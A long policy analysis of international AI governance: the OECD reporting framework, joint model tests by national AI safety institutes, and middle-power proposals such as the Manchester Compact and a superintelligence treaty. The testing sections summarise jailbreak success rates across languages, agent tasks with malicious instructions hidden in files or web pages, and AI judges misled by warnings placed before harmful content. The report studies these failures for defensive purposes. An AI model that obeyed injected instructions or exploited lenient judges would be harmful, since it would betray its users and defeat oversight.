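Japan started the process while it chaired the G7 in 2023, and the leaders endorsed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. The code recommends 11 actions, such as testing for risks before releasing a model, watching for misuse and incidents afterwards, publishing what the model can and can't do, and protecting its weights from theft. The G7 set no penalty for ignoring the code. About 50 countries joined a "friends group" in support of the process in 2024, which was easy because membership required almost nothing of them.

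At first the public had no simple way to see what companies were doing about the code. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire with seven sections on subjects such as risk evaluation, information security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers. Thirteen companies promised to take part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese firms. Meta and xAI were not among them. By September 2025, 20 organisations had filed reports.

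Suppose a company writes that it tests every major model for its ability to help with biological weapons and hires outside experts to try to defeat its safeguards. A reader learns that the company has a procedure, but not how a particular model scored, how long the experts had, or whether their findings ever delayed a release. The OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true, and no one else has that job.

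The reports still have some value because anyone can read them, unlike the documents that companies give the EU's AI Office. A company that lies in a report also takes a legal risk in countries that punish misleading statements to customers or investors. But a company with poor practices can avoid that risk by not filing a report.

The reporting framework was due for attention from the G7 in 2026 but received only a little. Tanner and colleagues note that an update came in May, alongside a meeting of digital and technology ministers, but that the leaders' texts at Évian the next month did not mention the process. The OECD can keep collecting reports without the leaders' help, but the omission removes one of the few pressures on companies that have never filed one.

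### A network of testers

The network of institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out plans to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to include countries at all levels of development. The members promised to share results "as appropriate", which lets each decide what to withhold.

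The statement doesn't make democracy or respect for human rights a condition of membership. The network is therefore not quite a values-based coalition, although its founders were mostly democracies that already worked closely with the United States.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done with their own names earlier that year. The narrower focus probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

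The network finished its first guidance on good practice around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which includes advice on choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping logs. The guidance is voluntary and intended for independent evaluators. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

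### Three governments give one model a maths test

The institutes ran their first joint exercise in October and November 2024, before the network's formal launch. American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They chose public tests on which strong models already scored well, because they wanted to learn about joint testing more than about Llama.

In one test, American, British and Singaporean teams each gave the same model mathematics problems for schoolchildren, showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model scored 96.4% in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's. Its error rate was almost three times as high in Singapore as in the United States.

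The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to the software that extracted the final answer from its response. After they corrected the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The gap was wider on a reading test, partly because this time the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions to see how much that mattered. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's.

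### Ten languages and five kinds of harm

In the second exercise, published in February 2025, the institutes checked whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore led the work and tested two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages that included Japanese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Britain also took part.

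The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. An AI judge marked two models' answers, and people then checked them. The human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. In Japan's own tests, trick prompts worked against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, so testing only in English would have badly underestimated how often they worked in Japanese.

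The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model being tested gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

Human reviewers also disagreed with each other. A French and an English reviewer saw similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the English reviewer thought the answer was too vague to help a wrongdoer. Canadian reviewers pointed out that one prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, although its copyright in Canada had expired in 2016. South Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

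The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Britain tested Mistral Large on about 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 longer hacking tasks. Japan and South Korea provided translations, and the United States and Singapore helped with the analysis. The teams agreed on their instructions to the model beforehand, which saved them much of the investigation that the first exercise had required.

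Kenya's part was more limited. It reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no record that it had direct access to the models or any say in choosing them. The paper classes this as "extractive collaboration". That label is a little harsh, since most members reviewed answers that Singapore had collected, but it is a fair warning that joining a network doesn't give a country the ability to test a model itself.

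### Agents with passwords and bank accounts

In the third exercise, in mid-2025, nine members tested AI agents. The United States was not among the named participants, although the testers used an American version of one of the hacking tests. Kenya had a larger role than before, writing ten of the fraud tasks and helping to analyse the cybersecurity results.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as making a fake identity, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and the agent had to avoid obeying it. In a third group, the agent could fail through carelessness, for instance by posting a list of messages without noticing that one contained a password.

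Depending on the language, one agent passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the other passed 14% to 35%. These rates were much lower than in the earlier conversation tests, though the models and tasks were different. Each result also came from a single run.

Some passing results were misleading. One agent did better at protecting sensitive information in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian reviewers thought this was because it was worse at using tools in Farsi and so failed to carry out the harmful instructions. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. AI judges were less reliable than in the second exercise. They disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and were usually too lenient. For example, when a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts,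 the AI judges classed the request as harmless.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two other models through 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. They started from the same settings and then each varied different ones, so the results show the effect of the settings more clearly than any disagreement between the three. Faults in the tests, such as missing files or a broken internet connection, also made a noticeable difference. They appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

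Singapore and South Korea returned to the question of differences between testers in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes how the two countries' institutes agreed on 12 routine jobs, such as preparing for a new employee's first day or handling a refund, then built separate versions of the test. None of the three agents they tested did every job both correctly and safely. The institutes also counted how often an agent failed before it reached any sensitive data, because otherwise an incompetent agent could get an excellent safety score.

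### Accepting another country's audit

The first exercise shows how mutual recognition could go wrong. Suppose a coalition had agreed that any model scoring at least 95% on the mathematics test could be sold in every member state. Llama would have passed in the United States and failed in Singapore, and the British result would have been too close to the threshold to decide, so a developer that could choose where to take the test would have chosen the United States.

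But in the same exercise, the three teams narrowed a gap of 6.5 percentage points to 1.6 once they could read each other's code and logs. Members of a coalition should therefore promise to share their records as well as their results, so that governments can find mistakes instead of having to take a certificate from abroad on trust.

That would be harder for the tests that matter most. A reader might learn how to make a biological weapon from the logs of a test on the subject. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators publish their purpose and methods but withhold such sensitive material. Governments would then have to exchange the withheld material in private, which limits full recognition to states that trust each other with secrets.

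Coalition members could also sensibly accept each other's warnings more quickly than their findings that a model is safe. If a skilled team gets a model to help design a pathogen, the model can do it, and other governments can act on that finding once they have checked it. If the team fails, the model may be harmless or the team may not have tried hard enough. On the reading test, for example, the American team's extra effort raised the score more than nine points above Britain's.

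Differences in law and culture matter less for catastrophic risks. Canada and Japan can reasonably disagree about whether an answer breaches copyright or is rude, but a working attack on a power grid is dangerous in both countries. Audits for extreme risks are therefore better suited to recognition by other countries than audits of everyday harms, provided the testers can solve the problems of secrecy and effort.

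### Access by agreement

The network completed three exercises in only about nine months, partly because most of the models it tested were free to download, so it didn't need a company's permission. Testing such models helps testers improve their methods, but gives governments no warning about a frontier model that has not yet been released.

An institute needs the developer's consent for that. Britain's institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. The minister responsible said many other countries then wanted to learn from the institute's work. British and American testers had jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, before the companies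 released them.

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A month later President Trump's executive order set up the voluntary scheme that gives the federal government early access. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't mention testing, puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and gives the centre's parent body only a consultative role. The American officials whom foreign institutes know best may therefore not be the first to see a new model.

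A company can also withdraw its consent. In September 2026, *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, stated that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. The article cited earlier reports and gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the company objected to the testing, was short of time or faced some restriction from the American government. Britain had no law obliging the company to hand over the model. The institute could ask again, rely on others' findings, or wait for the release and test the model with roughly the access a customer has.

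The episode supports Anthropic's own argument that governments should require outside testing by law. A voluntary system is weakest when a company has the most to lose from a bad result, which is also when the public most needs the test.

One advantage of voluntary testing is that developers may be franker with scientists who can't fine them, and may show them unfinished models that they would keep from a regulator for as long as possible. Legislators could preserve some of this advantage by requiring access but leaving punishment to a separate body. The testers would still have to tell that body about a serious danger, and companies might be less frank because they knew this. Some loss of frankness seems acceptable in exchange for required access, because frankness is of little use to an institute that never receives the model.

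### Britain's agreements with Canada and Norway

Britain has also made agreements with individual governments. Its agreement with Canada, renewed on 13 October 2026, goes further than the network's public commitments because the two countries will share information about AI security through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which have shared intelligence for decades. If British testers found that a new model could break into a widely used banking system, they could tell Canada without publishing details that criminals could use.

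The two governments also plan regular exchanges on the abilities of frontier models and how to test them. They will work on compatible security standards so that each government can recognise practices that meet the standards. They have promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. This is a modest start, but a tester who has spent six months in the other country's institute will understand its results better than someone who reads a summary.

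Norway's agreement, signed on 12 November, is looser. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible areas of cooperation, from computing infrastructure to defence. On frontier AI, the ministers agreed to explore sharing good practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. They named no channel for secret findings, and the statement creates no legal obligations. Norway is a close military ally of Britain, and the two ministers spoke of shared democratic values, but Norway is not a member of the Five Eyes. The difference between the agreements suggests long experience of keeping secrets together matters more than shared values when governments decide how much to tell each other.

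Neither agreement gives testers a right to see a company's model. Britain can share with Canada only what it has learned, and its confidentiality promises to the developer may limit what it can share. A government that wants early warnings from a friendly institute should ask whether that institute's contracts with companies allow it to give them.

### Whether China could join the tests

The joint exercises needed very little political trust. The testers mostly used public questions and downloadable models, and two of their main software tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, are free for anyone to use. A Chinese laboratory could have run the same tests without access to any secrets. It would also have been useful for the Mandarin tests, which Australia handled, and the Cantonese tests, which Canada handled.

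The Chinese academy that invited foreign organisations in July 2026 to pool their testing methods could, for example, agree with Singapore's institute to test one Chinese and one American open model. Each would run the tests separately, and they would then exchange logs and look for the causes of any differences. China wouldn't have to join the network or endorse its members' politics to do this. Singapore is a plausible partner because it has led much of the network's testing and has good relations with both China and the United States.

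Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would be much harder to share. The questions can be dangerous, and a method for drawing out a model's hacking abilities is also useful to a hacker. American officials would probably object if a network member gave such methods to Beijing, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about sharing their own. China could therefore take part in work on languages, fraud, the reliability of AI judges and the reporting of results, while the most sensitive tests stayed among close allies.

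Such limited cooperation would mainly help if a Chinese institute later warned that a model had become dangerous. Foreign testers who had already compared logs with the institute would know how it worked and where it tended to make mistakes, and could repeat the test in days if they had access to the model. The cooperation would not verify anything about China's unreleased models.

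## Middle-power coalitions and the proposed Manchester Compact

Middle powers, such as Canada, Britain, Japan and Brazil, have economic or diplomatic weight but are neither the United States nor China. Several have skilled testers, and a few make equipment that every advanced chip factory needs, but they get most of their frontier AI from American companies. When Washington cut off Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, allied governments could do little but wait. Some of them now want to build, buy or regulate AI together.

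### Carney's speech at Davos

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the case for middle-power coalitions at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. He described "a rupture, not a transition" in world politics (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). He said great powers were using tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce other countries, and that their markets and armies allowed them to act alone. He argued that a middle power that negotiates alone with a great power does so from weakness, and ends up competing with other middle powers to be the most accommodating.

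Suppose the American government offers a powerful new model early to any ally that drops its testing law. If Japan accepts and Canada refuses, Canada loses the model and the developer is barely affected. The developer would lose ten markets if ten countries refused together, but each country would still be tempted to make a separate deal, so the group would need a way to hold its members to the common position.

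Carney proposed "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues. On AI, Canada would work with like-minded democracies so that it never had to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (the companies that run the largest cloud data centres). He was less selective on other subjects, and mentioned new strategic partnerships with China and Qatar in the same speech.

His AI minister, Evan Solomon, developed the argument in London in October 2026, at an event that Chatham House advertised as *Sovereignty is not solitude* (2026). Solomon called for coalitions of like-minded countries to both build and govern secure, democratic technology, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

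Canada had already taken some steps in that direction. In February Solomon signed a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany, meant to strengthen both countries' AI capacity and reduce their dependence on foreign technology. He went on from Munich to Saudi Arabia to look for investment (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister seeks new investments in Germany, Saudi Arabia, India*). In September he brought together like-minded ministers to discuss AI safety, three days before Carney signed the Call for Control. But when reporters asked that week whether Canada was leading the international effort, Solomon talked about domestic legislation and the $150 million Canada was investing in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Le Journal de Joliette, *Le Canada travaille avec des partenaires sur la sécurité de l'IA*).

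### A shared frontier model

Building their own frontier models would give middle powers the most independence, but it would also cost the most. The fullest plan for doing so is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin School. It argues that mid-sized economies that rely on American or Chinese models risk data theft, poor terms of trade and being denied the supplier's best systems, while those that avoid these models may fall behind in productivity, science and defence.

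The researchers propose that these "bridge powers" form a partnership to develop competitive models. Members would coordinate their data centres and could share the cost of pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They would also pool specialised data and try to persuade leading researchers to return home.

The figures on computing power look discouraging for a middle-power coalition. The European Union has 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Abecassis and colleagues. The UN panel estimates that all countries outside the two leaders, including the EU's members, together have only about a tenth.

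However, a single model needs only a fraction of a country's capacity. Canada promised Canadian companies 500 megawatts of AI computing in its latest budget, according to BetaKit's *Q&A*. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that would power about 350,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier examples, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over eight days.

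Canada doesn't plan to use the capacity this way. Solomon wants it for smaller companies that can't get computing power because big firms buy it first. The government has not yet chosen the financial instruments. A multinational project would also have to buy most of its chips from Nvidia for the next few years, so the plan for independence would at first depend on the United States, which could delay or prevent the project by refusing export licences.

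The funding gap is at least as large. Canada has taken a $1.6 billion stake in Cohere, its leading model developer. France's Mistral recently raised $3.5 billion for data centres, according to The National's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI, middle powers must find* (2026). In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, or about $3.5 billion every ten days.

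Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership would probably need much more investment to keep up with the frontier. They argue that it should pursue research directions where scale matters less and focus on reliability, since banks and hospitals want tools they can trust and control. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That number overstates how much talent the partnership could easily recruit, because it includes people who left for California years ago and would have to give up very large salaries to return.

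The researchers cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Airbus shows that a government-backed consortium can catch up with an American leader, but it began in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year until 2003. A partnership on AI would have to move far faster. A more realistic aim would be a good model somewhat behind the frontier, which hospitals and power companies could keep using if Washington repeated its June order. That backup would be valuable, but it would not make anyone else's models safer.

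### Purchasing, market access and common standards

Middle powers could also influence developers through what they already buy and sell. For example, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could agree that no ministry, public hospital or army would buy a frontier model until outside evaluators had tested it to a common standard. A developer would need only one set of tests to sell to all of them, and if it skipped the tests it would lose customers in countries with about 760 million people. The governments could start with their own purchasing, which usually needs less legislation than a rule for private customers. Macron's proposal to make the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access would go further, because it would cover private sales too.

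Large developers have already accepted duties under European law to keep such a market. A wider group would make it harder for them to leave out one region, but it would also have to withstand American pressure. The Trump administration has used tariffs and other measures to push the EU to relax its digital rules, according to Business Standard. Members could also be worse off for refusing an untested model, especially if it was much better than the alternatives at finding weaknesses in their own computer networks. The threat to refuse a model would be most credible when several developers sold similar models and at least one had passed the tests.

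Middle powers look stronger on the supply side. The United States is the only superpower among the five chip producers whose support Belfield's agreement would need. The Netherlands has ASML, whose chip-printing machines are, in The National's view, as vital to the AI boom as Nvidia's chips. South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI chips use, Japan supplies essential chemicals and equipment, and Canada has minerals.

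Using these positions against the United States would be very hard. ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources developed in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by stopping ASML's production. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands also rely on American military protection. Even restricting sales to China is contentious in the Netherlands, where The National reports opposition to a new American measure that Anthropic supports. Supply-chain positions are probably more useful for protecting a coalition from mistreatment than for dictating safety rules to Washington. A country that supplies an irreplaceable part can reasonably ask for early warnings and reliable access to models in return.

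Common standards would be the least confrontational part of this approach. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, Canada and Britain are working on compatible security standards, and in October they agreed to identify priorities for wider international ones. Carney and Solomon also want a "global technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018.

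The financial board can't impose its recommendations, but American and Chinese authorities belong to it and can apply them at home. A technology board of middle powers only could compare risks and publish advice, but none of its members could apply that advice to a frontier laboratory in California or Beijing. Solomon said on 3 December that the technology board was urgently needed, days after Canada disclosed an AI-enabled attack on government systems. He would not say whether anyone had confirmed that the board would be created (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)).

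### A treaty to deter superintelligence

None of this would stop an American or Chinese company determined to build something dangerous. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, an AI policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, and took this as a reason to build a coalition strong enough to be heard, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Another participant had met staff at American AI companies who wanted middle powers to step in because they did not consider their own government reliable. That same week, Carney reportedly agreed at the G7 summit that the United States could lead an AI coalition, which fits awkwardly with his speech at Davos.

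A much more forceful proposal, summarised by eva b on the forum LessWrong, starts from the same weakness. It is a draft treaty that middle powers could use to prevent anyone, including superpowers, from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Its designers argue that middle powers can't win a race to build such a system. In their view, middle powers that do nothing can only ally with a superpower and hope that it keeps control of its AI and still respects their independence once nobody can resist it.

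The treaty would take effect when its signatories represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, a country could sign without antagonising the superpowers or paying for sanctions that were too weak to work.

The population requirement means that a club of rich democracies could not start the treaty alone, which partly answers Jordan Ryan's objection about legitimacy. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia produce well over a fifth of the world's output but have less than a tenth of its people, so they would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. India would be hard to persuade because it has joined Pax Silica, whose American leader warns against approaching AI mainly through restriction.

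Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them. The designers cite the chemical weapons and nuclear non-proliferation treaties as precedents for treating outsiders differently. A country could avoid the restrictions by joining and accepting inspections. For the inspections, the designers suggest borrowing the verification articles of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That draft assumes the United States and China would lead, whereas the middle-power treaty is meant to put enough pressure on them to make them join.

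Penalties would rise as a country outside the inspection system pursued more dangerous research:

- Members would begin by tightening their export controls.
- They would then sanction particular companies, officials or industries.
- A broad trade embargo would follow.
- As the last economic measure, they would cut all economic ties.

The treaty would define each red line and its penalty in advance, and all members would act together, so a superpower would know what to expect and could not easily single out one small country for retaliation. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to use force in self-defence.

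If inspectors or intelligence agencies learned that an American laboratory had crossed the first red line by letting AI systems run most of their own development, members would stop selling it chipmaking equipment. The laboratory could keep using its existing chips, perhaps for years, while the American government retaliated with tariffs or by cutting off access to models again. The retaliation would hurt members within weeks, but the shortage of new chips might come too late to affect the project.

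The restrictions on AI services would hurt members even earlier. Since neither leading power would belong at first, strict import rules would cut members off from nearly all frontier AI from the day the treaty took effect. Looser rules that exempted existing products would be easier to accept but would put less pressure on developers.

Experience with sanctions is also discouraging. The United States, the EU, Japan and others imposed severe sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the war has continued, even though Russia produces only about 2% of world output. The United States produces roughly a quarter at market exchange rates, so its economy would be larger than that of a coalition that had only just reached the treaty's threshold.

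The designers reply that the coalition would grow. Each new member would make trade with the group more valuable and staying outside more damaging. Eventually a superpower might join to isolate its rival, and the last holdout would face the rest of the world alone. This is possible, since each superpower cares a great deal about the other's progress. But whichever superpower was ahead would have the least reason to join and the most control over the chips and models that members needed.

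The designers say that the treaty depends on timing. Early on, diplomacy and trade might be enough. Once a superpower believed superintelligence was close, it might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at permanent victory, and even total economic isolation might fail to stop it. The remaining option is force, and this is the weakest part of the proposal. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and few governments would accept that a training run qualifies. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, so they probably would not believe a middle power that threatened to bomb their data centres. The threat would be very dangerous if they did believe it.

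Agreeing on red lines and responses beforehand is still useful without the right to use force. For example, middle powers could decide now which test result would lead all of them to suspend purchases of a model. They would be more likely to carry out that threat than a threat of force.

### Burnham's four aims

Britain has chosen a much gentler approach. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20 group of the largest economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency.

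10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept away from bad actors.

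Governments could act on the second aim soonest. Britain is already considering a law requiring serious AI incidents to be reported, and the G20 could agree on a reporting form and deadline without opening any laboratories to outside experts. Independent checks would be harder, because the compact would have to specify who chooses the experts and what they may see.

Human control is hardest of all, because nobody knows how to guarantee it for much more capable systems. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for such systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Governments could promise to hold back systems that fail a test of control, but they would first have to agree on the test. Burnham's four aims do not include this commitment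 or any threshold or penalty.

The aims may have been drafted in a hurry. Burnham's team worked on them the weekend before his committee appearance, according to a Politico report cited by the Greek site Enikos. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said they still needed a lot of work. A Labour MP complained that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

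Britain brings useful expertise to the talks through its AI Security Institute, and Burnham has offered to share that expertise with other countries. The institute's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain's latest budget added £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, but only part of that will pay for model tests because it also covers protecting schools and hospitals.

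### The willing and the necessary

Britain plans to move from technical standards to a political agreement. Its institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Florida in December 2026. The officials who prepare the summits, known as sherpas, will hold their first meetings that month or in January and meet again in March. The leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

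This timetable is too slow by Burnham's own account, since he told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. Yet Andrew Strait, who worked at the British institute until August, expects complete technical standards to take years to develop. Some officials therefore favour two stages. Companies would first follow standards that they largely police themselves, many of which already exist or are being prepared. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later, and the officials expect the United States, China or both to resist it.

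One senior figure familiar with the discussions told Politico that Britain needed something like a "coalition of the willing", the name of the group of countries that supports Ukraine. Another said that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. But Britain can't fully combine this approach with the G20's, because a coalition of the willing goes ahead without countries that object, while the G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that its plan needs the United States and China on board, which is correct if the compact is meant to govern most frontier models.

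American consent looks hard to get. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and he told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist" scheme to control AI. That same month, an account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over the technology. Chinese officials may suspect the same of standards from a British institute that works closely with American developers.

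Gordon Brown faced a more favourable situation in 2009, when Britain last led the G20, because the financial crisis had given governments their own reasons to want tighter rules. AI has caused no comparable crisis so far, and both leading powers still see advantages in moving quickly.

### The Carolina Principles

The G20's most recent text on AI takes a different approach. In September 2026, technology ministers and other representatives met in North Carolina and unanimously endorsed a set of American guidelines, the Carolina Principles. Business Standard reports that under these principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, weigh the downsides of delaying useful products, and work more closely with companies when vetting new technologies.

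Under this approach, a medicines regulator would check an AI system that recommended drugs, and a financial regulator would check one that approved loans. This is sensible for those products but works less well for a general model that could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, because no single sector's regulator would be responsible for testing it before release.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at the meeting that governments should regulate actual harm rather than hypothetical harm. Later that month, the Call for Control took nearly the opposite view, asking for tests before release. Australia, Canada, Germany and Turkey, all G20 members, signed that statement too. They could defend signing both, since an institution that sets standards isn't necessarily a regulator, and neither text is binding. But the overlap suggests that the principles won unanimous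 support in North Carolina partly because they required little.

The principles do not rule out the Manchester Compact. An existing institute could test models without becoming a regulator, and companies could report incidents to agencies that already handle cyberattacks. The American text even favours joint vetting by governments and industry, so Burnham could present common tests as a way to carry out that vetting. He would have much more trouble with a new international inspectorate, or with a compact that required every member to set up an AI regulator.

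### The Paris Call

France has gone ahead with a smaller group. Its Paris Call of November 2026 began with six countries and AI companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is closer to a coalition of the willing than anything Britain has produced, but it isn't a coalition of democracies, because Bahrain has signed it.

The commitments are more detailed than those in the Carolina Principles. ABC Color reports that developers promised to accept outside evaluation, publish their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and strengthen internal oversight. The public collection of test results will use standard formats and leave out sensitive findings.

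Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could help the worried employees the participant in Ottawa described. They also promised to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. If an American company's AI agent deleted records at a Norwegian hospital, for instance, the hospital would know whom it could sue and where.

The signatories agreed only to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, and the French presidency's announcement includes no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A developer could therefore delay an evaluation for a year without clearly breaking its promise.

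Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but were not among the six original signatories. Burnham offered the British institute's help and promised to raise the subject at the G20. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. That flexibility would make it easier for more countries to join, but a common test would be less useful if each government applied it differently.

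The companies' signatures may matter more than most of the governments'. France and Canada have their own developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic build models at the frontier, and they accepted outside evaluation in a text that the US government did not sign. A middle-power coalition can evidently deal with American companies directly. It would still rely on their goodwill, and Washington could stop a company from giving foreigners access, as the June order showed.

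### The December summit

As of 5 December 2026, G20 leaders were due to meet later that month at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami, and consider formally adopting the Carolina Principles. Burnham was expected to outline his plans as he took over the presidency. According to Enikos, no separate technology session was expected, and the war in Ukraine would probably dominate the meeting. British officials intended to promote the four aims in private conversations. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, expected only a general statement on AI and thought detailed talks would wait until 2027.

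If the leaders adopt the principles, Britain will begin its presidency with a new G20 text that advises against AI regulators. It could still seek agreement before Manchester on reporting incidents and comparing test results, since both would fit that text. Britain would probably have to pursue compulsory outside evaluation through a smaller group, starting with the countries that signed in Paris. The sherpas' March meeting will be a good time to decide which aims to pursue through the G20 and which through the smaller group.

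## When a small coalition grows and when it stalls

Governments that can't get a strong text through the G20 may start with a smaller group and hope that others join later. Some small groups have grown until almost every country followed their rules, while others never attracted the countries that mattered most. Economists and political scientists have studied why since the early 1990s, mostly by looking at environmental treaties. They describe a tension between depth (how much an agreement requires of its members) and breadth (how many of the relevant states belong).

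### Ten states and one safety rule

No court can make a sovereign state join a treaty or stay in one, so an agreement lasts only if its members prefer being in it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share a problem. The reason is free riding, which Barrett (1998) explains with a simple model in *A Theory of International Cooperation*.

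Suppose ten equal states can each adopt safety rules for frontier AI. A state that adopts them loses 3.5, because its companies release products later and it has to pay for evaluators. Each adopter makes the world safer, which is worth 1 to every state, including the adopter.

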